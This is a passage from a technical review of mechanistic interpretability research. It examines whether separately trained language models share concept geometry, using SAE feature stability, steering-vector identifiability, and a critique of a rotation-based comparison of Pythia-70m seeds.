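The noise in the estimated direction adds up over all $d$ dimensions, but a classifier is affected only by the noise along the one direction it uses. With $L = 4\sigma$, 2,000 dimensions and 30 pairs per half, the agreement is only 0.11. Each estimate then has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.33$ with the true direction, which is enough to classify 74% of new messages correctly, compared with 98% for the true direction. Raising the agreement to 0.9 would take about 2,250 pairs per half.

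Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why accurate probes in two seeds are weak evidence of a shared direction. Probe weights were also less reproducible than average differences, which had higher split-half agreement in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that Said and colleagues could test.

Split-half agreement gives a reference value for comparisons between models. If two models have exactly the same direction after alignment, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expected cosine is

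$$\sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)}, \qquad g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' split-half agreements and $g$ corrects for each half using only half the data. With agreements of 0.8 in both models, the expected cosine is 0.89. With agreements of 0.1, it is 0.18, so a researcher who found a cosine of 0.18 between two seeds could easily mistake identical directions for unrelated ones.

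Said and colleagues applied this formula to texts from different sources within one model. They compared native messages with the same messages after machine translation into English and back, and the cosine was above the reference value in all fifteen comparisons. Both sets contained the same sentences, so they probably shared many of the same errors. Two seeds tested on the same prompts could look too similar for the same reason. Testing each model on a different half of the topics would avoid this, and the reference value would then be $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$.

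### Steering vectors that differ but work alike

Steering vectors can vary even when the training examples stay the same. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as $3x + 2$, under meaningless codenames. They froze the model and trained a single vector, which they added to its activations at each codename. With this vector the model could describe the function in words or code.

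They then trained the vector for one function five times with different seeds. The five vectors had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious alternative, the average activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. All five vectors come from one model and share its coordinate system, so a rotation cannot explain the difference. Equally dissimilar steering vectors from two separately trained models would therefore not show that the models themselves differ.

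One explanation is that part of the vector has no effect once it passes through later layers. For a small steering vector $v$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activations. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have approximately the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that a vector's effect on the output does not determine its direction. But $J$ depends on the prompt, so the two vectors are fully interchangeable only if $Jv_0 = 0$ on every prompt of interest.

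Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They compared average-difference vectors with the first principal component of the activations for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the vectors' effects on the text differed little. But the steering strengths were modest, so the effects may have been similar only because neither vector changed the text much.

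### Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands of feature directions in no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors (the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$) and once using the decoder vectors (the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$). They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

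For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. The threshold for counting a feature as shared, a cosine of 0.7, is fairly lenient because it allows an angle of 46°. But it is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 131,000 others in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.1. The cosines formed two clusters, one high and one low, so moving the threshold slightly would not change the 30% figure much.

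On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, the share was 42%. An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, so the figure is somewhat uncertain. Adding more SAEs to the comparison increased the number of matched features slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the others.

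Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret, so a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted well when it would be active, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

The overlap depends heavily on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. The overlap also depends on the activation rule. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token, while the older ReLU type penalises the sum of the coefficients. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares these types on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per SAE. It counts a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other seeds have a feature whose decoder cosine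 with it is 0.7 or more, and as unstable if at most 5% do.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct the activations less accurately. With more training, the share of TopK features that are unstable falls, then levels off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

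Using one SAE for all the language models in a comparison, as McCann did with Pythia-70m, removes this source of disagreement.

### Unmatched features in recurring subspaces

In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used 96 TopK SAEs, the unstable features were active less often than the stable ones. They tended to respond to spellings, such as words starting with "Tro", so they are not simply noise. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the experimenters compensated for their lower activity by removing four times as many of them as stable features.

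The decoder vectors of unstable features also fell in similar regions from one SAE to the next. The leading directions among one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as that SAE's own leading directions did. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features by their decoder vectors worked almost as well on another.

An artificial example shows how a subspace can recur across seeds even if the features learned within it vary. The data contained 100 true features in 32 dimensions, of which eighty pointed in general directions and twenty lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of vectors can reconstruct the data about equally well when twenty directions share two dimensions, and the seed affects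 which set the SAE learns.

In GPT-2 the recurring subspace is much larger. The unstable features effectively occupy 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length, so some of the overlap between two such subspaces is expected by chance. The classifier is better evidence, because it could transfer to another SAE only if unstable features differ from the rest in a consistent way.

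Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, report a similar contrast between directions and subspaces for another method. They learned 256 directions along which a model's activations move when the meaning of a sentence changes but hardly move when only the wording does. They repeated the training with five seeds on each of seven language models and matched the directions between runs:

| Compared with | Average cosine of matched directions | Subspace similarity |
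|---|---|---|
| Another seed | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| The common starting directions | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Random directions | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.21 to 0.31 |

All five runs began from the same principal components, which may explain part of their agreement. Even so, only 24 to 47% of the directions had a match above 0.9, and runs from independent starting points might agree less.

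### Perpendicular directions and simplices without concepts

The second baseline became an issue with claims about how models represent categories. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent a category such as "animal" by a vector, and a set of categories by a polytope, a solid with one corner per category. In the simplest case the polytope is a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron. Their theory also predicts right angles in hierarchies, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". They tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

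*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis on cases where the patterns should not appear: five made-up categories of unrelated objects, a set of emotions, and the same animal categories with random vectors in place of the trained output vectors. The right angles and simplices still appeared. Even "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions.

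The simplices are unsurprising, because any few dozen points in a space of 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly form a simplex, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line.

The right angles come partly from the high dimension and partly from whitening, a step that rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Let $G$ be the table of output vectors, with one row for each of $V$ tokens, $d$ columns and the mean removed. The whitened table is $\tilde G = G\,(G^{\mathsf T}G/V)^{-1/2}$, and its dot products are

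$$\tilde G\tilde G^{\mathsf T} = V\,G(G^{\mathsf T}G)^{-1}G^{\mathsf T} = V P,$$

where $P$ is a projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace. The squared entries of any such projection add up to exactly $d$. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths and $V$ is much larger than $d$, it follows that the typical cosine between two tokens is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.02 for $d = 2{,}048$, whatever the model has learned.

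The right angles in hierarchies follow from this. Suppose any three tokens, such as "spoon", "Tuesday" and "seven", have perpendicular whitened vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1. If we group them into a made-up category with the average vector $m = (a+b+c)/3$, then $m\cdot a = m\cdot m = 1/3$. Therefore $m\cdot(a - m) = 0$, so the category vector is perpendicular to the step from it to its member $a$.

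This does not refute the theory, but right angles alone are poor evidence for it. Split-half agreement, which compares the directions estimated from two halves of a word list, would separate real categories from made-up ones. The two directions should be similar for a list of animals and nearly perpendicular for a list of unrelated objects.

### Controls for comparisons between seeds

If two seeds both place gender at right angles to tense, or both arrange animal categories as a simplex, this is almost no evidence that they learned the same geometry, because two random tables would agree in the same way. Average cosines after whitening are equally uninformative. Individual entries of $P$ depend on training, so agreement between seeds on which pairs of tokens have unusually large cosines is real evidence. But whitened cosines are unchanged by any invertible linear map between the models, including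 one that changes how parallel the steps were before whitening.

Parallelism is less exposed to this problem, since unrelated steps in a high-dimensional space have a cosine near 0. Steps that share a word are an exception. With random vectors of equal length, the steps from $b$ to $a$ and from $b$ to $c$ have a cosine of about 0.5. Shuffling the labels, as Ito and colleagues did with brain scans, gives a chance level that includes this effect if the shuffled steps share words in the same way.

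When testing whether a direction transfers from one seed to another, the control should use the same shuffled labels in both models. If the two models differed only by a rotation, a direction between two meaningless groups of words would transfer as well as the gender direction. A perfect match for gender would then be real, but it would reflect a similarity in how the models represent words in general rather than anything specific to gender.

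Some tests that shuffle labels are easy to pass. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits linear maps that predict a word's parent category, and reports that accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B falls from 0.84 to 0.018 when each test word gets a wrong parent. A large fall was certain, because predictions that are right 84% of the time can match wrong labels at most 16% of the time. Refitting the maps on shuffled labels would test whether the method also finds structure in meaningless categories.

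*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) scores how closely the arrangement of word vectors matches the one predicted for a tree of 15 concepts, and it checks that score with two more informative shuffles. One assigns vectors from anywhere in the vocabulary to the tree, which tests whether the words' meanings matter. The other rearranges only the 15 vectors within the tree, which tests whether their positions in the hierarchy matter. The score's chance level is one third, because two random 5-dimensional subspaces of a 15-dimensional space overlap by that much on average.

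Untrained models serve as a control for CKA and neighbour overlap. Two transformers with random weights tend to give similar vectors to sentences that share many words, so they can agree on which sentences are close without having learned anything. The stability of SAE features, however, depends mostly on the model being trained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, although automatic explanations of their features could still score highly.

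An untrained model has not learned word frequencies, so comparing trained models with untrained ones cannot show how much agreement comes from frequency alone. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) keeps the trained models but scrambles their input, reassigning words at random among the positions in six sentence templates. CKA between different language models was much higher for the real sentences than for the scrambled ones at every layer, and the gap grew in the deeper layers.

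The most thorough control is to retrain on shuffled text, which preserves word frequencies but destroys the contexts. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, did this for skip-gram and GloVe on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, and also compared each set of vectors with random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. A word's close neighbours spread out in about 27 dimensions for skip-gram, against 61 for the Gaussian vectors. After training on shuffled text, only 13% of this difference remained, so most of it depends on which words occur together.

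Neighbouring words also shared more of their own neighbours in skip-gram than in the Gaussian vectors, but here training on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. In the shuffled models, but not in the original, the overlap came from a few hub words that were neighbours of a great many others. Two seeds could therefore have similar overlap without any similarity in how they represent meaning.

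Retraining a language model on shuffled text would take as much compute as training another seed. The untrained control takes much less compute for the Pythia models, because van der Wal and colleagues saved a checkpoint of every run before its first training step.

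## Nine Pythia-70m models compared by rotation

McCann ran the most direct test of whether Pythia seeds differ by a rotation, comparing nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The experiments show that a rotation removes much of the disagreement between seeds. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinate systems that differ by a uniformly random rotation, and calls this polymorphism. That would give every seed the same concept geometry, but the experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. The main score gives little evidence about whether individual concepts match, and one reported figure is hard to reconcile with random rotation.

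### A small model that checks brackets

McCann first worked with a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It takes sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at each position, the current bracket's type, the nesting depth, and whether the sequence has broken the rules so far. In one group of five seeds, four models used the first model's trained input and output weights, which stayed frozen. The five models in a second group shared no weights.

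McCann trained an SAE on one seed's residual stream and applied it to the other seeds. Explained variance was negative at every internal site. Mismatched coordinates can easily cause this. For example, if the reconstruction is as long as the true activation (both measured from the mean) but perpendicular to it, the squared error is twice the activation's squared length, and explained variance is −1.

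McCann then computed the Procrustes rotation $R$ between two models' activations on the same sequences, used it to rotate the second model's activations into the first model's coordinates, and applied the same SAE again. Explained variance rose above 0.96 at every internal site, in both groups of seeds.

The weights did not match nearly as well. McCann searched for the reordering of heads and neurons and the rotation that would bring two seeds' weights together. In the group with frozen input and output weights, the worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of at least 0.26, against a threshold of 0.001 set in advance. The effects of removing each of ten components also correlated only moderately between models, at 0.52 to 0.69. The models' outputs were nearly identical, but these seeds are not rotated copies of one network, even if their activations are close to rotations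 of one another. McCann proposed the rotation to explain these failures, so the thresholds set in advance did not test it.

### The same procedure on Pythia

For Pythia-70m, McCann recorded activations on 256 sequences of 256 tokens from the Pile, at seven sites in the residual stream. The SAE came from seed 1, and the activations to reconstruct came from the other eight seeds. The Pythia seeds share no input or output weights.

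| Models | Explained variance, no rotation | Explained variance, rotated | Distance of $R$ from the identity | Expected for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, shared input and output weights | Negative | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Bracket model, nothing shared | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |

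The Pythia scores are averages over seeds at each site. Without a rotation, the scores were negative at every site from the third layer on. With a rotation, they were highest in the middle layers and lowest before the first layer.

### How the random-rotation test works

A rotation of 512 dimensions consists of turns in 256 separate planes. A turn by an angle $\theta$ gives $R$ two eigenvalues, $e^{i\theta}$ and $e^{-i\theta}$, which are points on a circle of radius 1. For the identity, which moves nothing, all the angles are 0. The distance of $R$ from the identity depends only on these angles:

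$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}R = 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}(1-\cos\theta_k).$$

If every rotation is equally likely, the trace of $R$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $d = 512$, the distance is then about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. McCann fitted 56 rotations, one for each of eight seeds at each of seven sites. Their average distance was 31.99, and the middle 80% lay between 31.94 and 32.03.

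A distance of 32 means only that the cosines of the angles average about zero, so McCann also examined how the angles were distributed. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared all 28,672 angles from the fitted rotations with 5,120 from simulated random rotations. The test statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.0027, with a p-value of 1.000.

That p-value is weaker evidence of randomness than it looks. The test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation are spread around the circle much more evenly than independent points would be. Random rotations therefore nearly always give a p-value close to 1, but so do many rotations that are far from random. For example, a matrix that shifts each coordinate up one position, with coordinate 512 moving to position 1, only renumbers the coordinates. Yet it is exactly 32 from the identity,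 and its angles are perfectly evenly spaced. McCann ruled out renumbering separately, because the nearest permutation was 29.6 away from $R$, about what one would expect for a random matrix. But other structured rotations could pass both tests.

The fit can also look random because of directions the model hardly uses. McCann compared one bracket model with itself at steps 30,000 and 58,000. At the input embedding, an SAE transferred between the two checkpoints without any rotation and with an explained variance of at least 0.90, so the coordinates had barely changed. Yet the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.31 expected for a random one. This is probably because the model's nine meaningful tokens and six position signals occupy at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions, and the data don't determine how $R$ should turn the rest. A rotation that left 15 dimensions alone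 and turned the other 49 at random would be about $\sqrt{98} \approx 9.9$ from the identity.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, checking whether the original axes of two models match better than randomly rotated ones. They paired each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Then they rotated one model at random and repeated the matching. If the models' coordinate frames were related by a uniformly random rotation, the extra rotation would make no difference.

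In pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes including 70 million parameters, the correlation at the end of training was only 0.009 to 0.017 higher on the original axes than on rotated ones. Before training, the average difference was 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000. de Varda and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may be responsible, which fits the earlier caveat that the argument for arbitrary axes is only approximate under Adam. The axes of two seeds are therefore almost, but not completely, unrelated. The difference hardly matters for concept geometry, because any rotation preserves it.

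Whether a single rotation works throughout the model matters more. All layers share one residual stream, so an exact rotated copy of a transformer has the same rotation at every layer. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore aligns two separately trained transformers by fitting one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream, along with reorderings of the neurons and heads in each layer. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each site and did not report whether the seven rotations for a pair of seeds were similar. If they differ greatly in directions that the model uses, a concept direction would need a different rotation at each layer, and the two models would not be even approximately rotated copies of each other.

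### What explained variance leaves out

Let $y_i$ be the rotated activation of the second model on token $i$, $\hat y_i$ the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\bar y$ the mean activation. Explained variance is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2}.$$

The formula does not include the first model's activation on token $i$, so the score measures how well the SAE can rebuild the rotated vectors, but not whether they match the first model's vectors for the same tokens.

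Suppose both models represent gender along one axis and tense along another, with equal variance. If an alignment mistakenly swapped the two axes, an SAE with features for both could still reconstruct every vector perfectly, so explained variance would be 1 even though every feature responded to the wrong concept. A proof in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes a related point about linear autoencoders. If the decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1, the reconstruction is $WW^{\mathsf T}h$. Replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, gives $WQQ^{\mathsf T}W^{\mathsf T}h$, which is the same vector, so the reconstruction doesn't determine the individual features.

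A Procrustes fit on matched tokens would not normally confuse gender with tense, but McCann's own control shows that the SAE score depends little on whether concepts match. The SAEs for the bracket model scored 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise, which contains no concepts but had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The rotated activations of other seeds scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. McCann used the noise to show how badly the SAEs fail without a rotation, but it also shows that a rotation could achieve most of the improvement just by aligning the directions in which the two models vary most. McCann reports no noise baseline for Pythia.

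At one of the early sites, the average explained variance was 0.75 before any rotation, even though the rotations fitted there looked as random as the others. Evidently, an SAE can do fairly well on activations in what appears to be an unrelated coordinate system.

Unusually large activations could also inflate the score. de Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token of a text, and sometimes the last, had activations orders of magnitude longer than the rest. These inflated their results until they excluded those tokens. McCann does not mention excluding any. First tokens make up only 256 of the 65,536 tokens in the Pythia sample, but if their activations were 30 times as long as the others, they would account for about 78% of the total squared length. The SAE could then score well mainly by reconstructing the first tokens' activations.

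As far as McCann's description shows, the rotations were not scored on held-out text. The same 65,536 tokens were used to both train and evaluate the SAEs. This is probably a smaller problem for the rotations than for the SAEs. Each rotation has 130,816 free parameters, and the sample contains about 33.6 million numbers per model, or roughly 256 per parameter. A rotation could hardly memorise that much data, although it may still fit noise in directions with little variance.

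A better control would shuffle one model's tokens before fitting the rotation, which destroys every true match. The fit would still tend to pair high-variance directions with each other. If explained variance stayed close to 0.9, the original score would be poor evidence of shared concepts. Reporting the remaining distance between matched activations would also help. Nelson and colleagues reported it for two Pythia-160M models. Their result is better evidence than the SAE scores that a rotation brings the two models' vectors for the same text close together.

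### Individual features agree only partly

McCann also compared the two models token by token. The SAE trained on seed 1 gives each feature a coefficient on every token, so one can correlate a feature's coefficients on seed 1 with its coefficients on another seed. These are the results for Pythia, over the seven sites:

| | No rotation | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |
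| Share of features above 0.5 | 0 to 8.3% | 15.1% to 50.8% |

This is the best evidence in the study that the rotation aligns content as well as variance, because unrelated noise with the right covariance would give correlations near zero. But at a correlation of 0.44, one model's coefficients account for only about 19% of the variance in the other's. The bracket models did better, with averages of 0.27 to 0.74 after rotation. Agreement in Pythia was lowest at the last site, just before the output weights.

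McCann concludes that the rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. That may be true of the activations as a whole, but not of a typical feature. Explained variance can be high even when many features have no counterpart, because a few features can carry most of the variance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the features that recurred across SAE seeds also carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction.

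The correlations may also understate how much the models share. A feature's coefficient is zero until the activation passes a threshold, so a small error in alignment can switch off a rarely active feature on most of the tokens where it should be active. A concept direction computed as the difference between two class averages has no such threshold, so concept directions could agree better than SAE features do. McCann did not test this by rotating a concept direction from one seed into another and measuring the cosine.

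### Dictionary cosines that are too high

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and matched the decoder vectors of different SAEs by cosine similarity, without any rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5, and the average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. At the last site, the share of features with such a match fell to 62%.

These values are hard to square with random rotation. If the second model's activations are a randomly rotated version of the first's, then its feature directions should be rotated in the same way. A direction from the first dictionary would then be unrelated to all 4,096 directions in the second. In $d$ dimensions, the expected best cosine among $N$ unrelated directions is at most about

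$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4096}{512}} \approx 0.18.$$

The match is also better than expected for two SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different starting weights shared only 30% of their features. They used a stricter criterion and much larger dictionaries, but it would still be surprising if changing the language model as well raised the figure to 99%.

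McCann proposes that the decoder directions agree across seeds while the encoders receive activations in rotated coordinates. However, an SAE's encoder and decoder work on the same activations. The decoder has to reconstruct the second model's activations in that model's own coordinates, so a random rotation should affect it as much as the encoder.

A more likely explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same weights and their decoders changed little during training. If two copies of a starting vector each turn about 16 degrees in unrelated directions, each has a cosine of about 0.96 with the start, and the two have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other. A dictionary that stayed near its random start could still give good reconstructions, because weighted sums of 4,096 directions can produce almost any vector in 512 dimensions. This would also help explain why the bracket model's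 SAEs reconstruct noise so well.

McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, so a shared start remains a conjecture. One could easily test it by retraining the SAEs from different starting weights, or by applying the fitted rotation to one dictionary before matching. If the rotation account is right, applying the rotation should improve the match. If a shared start explains the agreement, a random-looking rotation should reduce the average best cosine from 0.92 to below 0.2. Until someone runs such a test, the 0.92 figure is not good evidence that the seeds learned the same features.

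### Steering vectors without the rotation

In the bracket model, McCann made three steering vectors from differences between class averages in seed 0 and added them, unchanged, to the other seeds that shared its input and output weights. The vector for nesting depth had almost the same effect in the other seeds. The vector that suppresses the "broken rules" output needed about four times the dose. The third, which strengthens the signal for closing brackets, had no effect in seed 0 at a low dose but reduced accuracy by 0.183 in the others. McCann attributes the differences to the frozen output weights, which fix some directions and leave others free to rotate.

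The Pythia tests used three vectors from layer 3 of seed 1, for sentiment, the choice of a name, and the size of numbers. Each came from 20 sentences per class. When McCann added these vectors to the other seeds, the output distributions changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as in seed 1, measured by KL divergence.

McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a change and not its direction. A sentiment vector could have made the text more positive, more negative or incoherent. We would not expect a reversal from a random rotation either, because the unrotated vector should be nearly perpendicular to the correct one. The results do show that one should not move steering vectors between seeds in raw coordinates. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would have shown whether the transferred vectors had any effect specific to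 their concepts.

McCann never tried rotated steering vectors on Pythia. The abstract says a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between models, and the discussion recommends rotating them first, but all the reported tests used unrotated vectors. A post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement from rotating them among the predictions that could prove the account wrong.

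### One early and one late checkpoint

McCann also compared the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m run at layer 3. The SAE had an explained variance of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised the second score to 0.73, so the two checkpoints differ by more than a rotation.

The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, the average cosine of its angles was about 0.72, compared with about 0 between seeds. McCann describes this as about half of the range covered by different seeds. That is true of the distance, but nearly all rotations in 512 dimensions lie about 32 from the identity, and only a vanishingly small fraction lie within 17. The late model therefore keeps much of the early model's coordinate frame.

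Some features may not exist yet at the early checkpoint, and no rotation could produce them. Two studies of other models used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several checkpoints at once with a separate encoder and decoder for each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones emerge later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature that responds to prepositions made almost all of its contribution to subject–verb agreement at the last of these checkpoints.

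A change of scale is another possible cause, since a rotation cannot lengthen or shorten vectors. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) rescale the output vectors of each checkpoint before comparing them, so that overall growth does not count as a change. McCann centred the activations before fitting the rotation but does not mention rescaling them. The choice of checkpoint could also matter. He, Shen and colleagues found that the output vectors of larger Pythia models reorganise between about steps 500 and 1,600, so a checkpoint from before this reorganisation might fit even less well than step 3,000.

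The size of the gap is very uncertain because it was measured with only one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work and asks for a systematic sweep.

Nobody seems to have repeated either the checkpoint comparison or the SAE transfer between the nine seeds. The closest independent evidence is the rotation that Nelson and colleagues fitted between two Pythia-160M models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) also fitted rotations between separately trained models, but those models differed in language as well as seed.

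McCann would consider the account refuted if a rotation failed to improve on raw coordinates for some pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. This test is very lenient, because any rotation that lines up the high-variance directions is likely to raise explained variance, whether or not the models share concepts. A stricter replication would use held-out text, SAEs with different starting weights, and a rotation fitted to shuffled tokens as a control. It would not need much computing power, since the original Pythia experiments took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card.

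## Moving a concept vector from one language model to another

McCann never tested whether a rotated steering vector works in another Pythia seed. Other researchers have tested such transfers, but between models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) contains the most thorough test. The hypothesis in the title is that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

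### How the test works

To move the concept "elephant" from model A to model B, researchers compute a vector for each of several thousand words in both models. They leave out "elephant" and words with the same stem, and use the rest to fit a map from A's vectors to B's. Then they apply the map to A's elephant vector, add the result to B's activations, and check whether B becomes more likely to write "elephant".

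Researchers leave the tested word out when fitting the map, because a flexible map could memorise the word pairs it was fitted on. They also steer the second model with the transferred vector, because cosine similarities alone can mislead. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that dissimilar steering vectors in Gemma can have the same effect, and Ren and colleagues found that closely matched vectors in BERT can still be unusable.

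Model B's own elephant vector gives roughly the best result one could expect from a vector moved over from model A. For a lower baseline, researchers shuffle which word in A is paired with which word in B before fitting the map. They can also fit an unrestricted linear map to see how much worse a rotation does because it can't stretch the space.

If success is judged only by the target word, the transferred vector needs to match model B's own vector only roughly. If the two have a cosine of 0.5, adding a small amount of the transferred vector has about half the effect of adding the same amount of B's own, and doubling the amount compensates.

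### Why different families are a harder test

Models from different families differ in training text, tokenizer, architecture and vector width, as well as in random seed. If a concept vector transfers between them despite these differences, we would expect two models that differ only in seed to agree at least as well.

The test does not show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the seed, because any other difference between the models could also make a transfer fail. A transfer could also succeed because the models were trained on much of the same text, even if different text about the same world would have produced a different geometry. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* that most of their language models were trained on overlapping collections of web pages, books, code and Wikipedia.

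Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between model families grows with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levels off. The largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million parameters, so good transfer between large models is weaker evidence about these smaller ones.

### Vectors defined by their effect on the output

Murphy and Brostow do not average activations to get a word's vector. They use the direction at a given layer that most raises the word's output score. Let $u_t$ be the output vector of word $t$, and let $J_\ell$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the last layer. They sum these derivatives over the current and later positions in a text and average the result over many texts. The word's vector is then

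$$v_t = J_\ell^{\mathsf T}u_t.$$

Adding a small vector $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the score of word $t$ by about $v_t\cdot\delta$, where $v_t$ is the word's vector at that layer. For example, suppose a change of $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ at layer $\ell$ becomes $(2\delta_1+\delta_2,\ \delta_2)$ at the last layer, and the output vector for "dog" is $(1,0)$. The score of "dog" then changes by $2\delta_1+\delta_2$, so its vector at layer $\ell$ is $(2,1)$.

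The 23 language models came from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families and had between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow chose 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five families and, for each model, made a table of the cosines between every pair of word vectors. They compared tables from different families using a version of CKA that gives unrelated tables a score of about 0.

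| Word vectors compared | CKA between families |
|---|---|
| First block | 0.50 |
| Late layers | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Late layers, transformer blocks reset to random weights | 0.57 |
| Word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

The agreement in late layers therefore does not come only from the output vectors. In the first block, however, the models agree less than their output vectors do.

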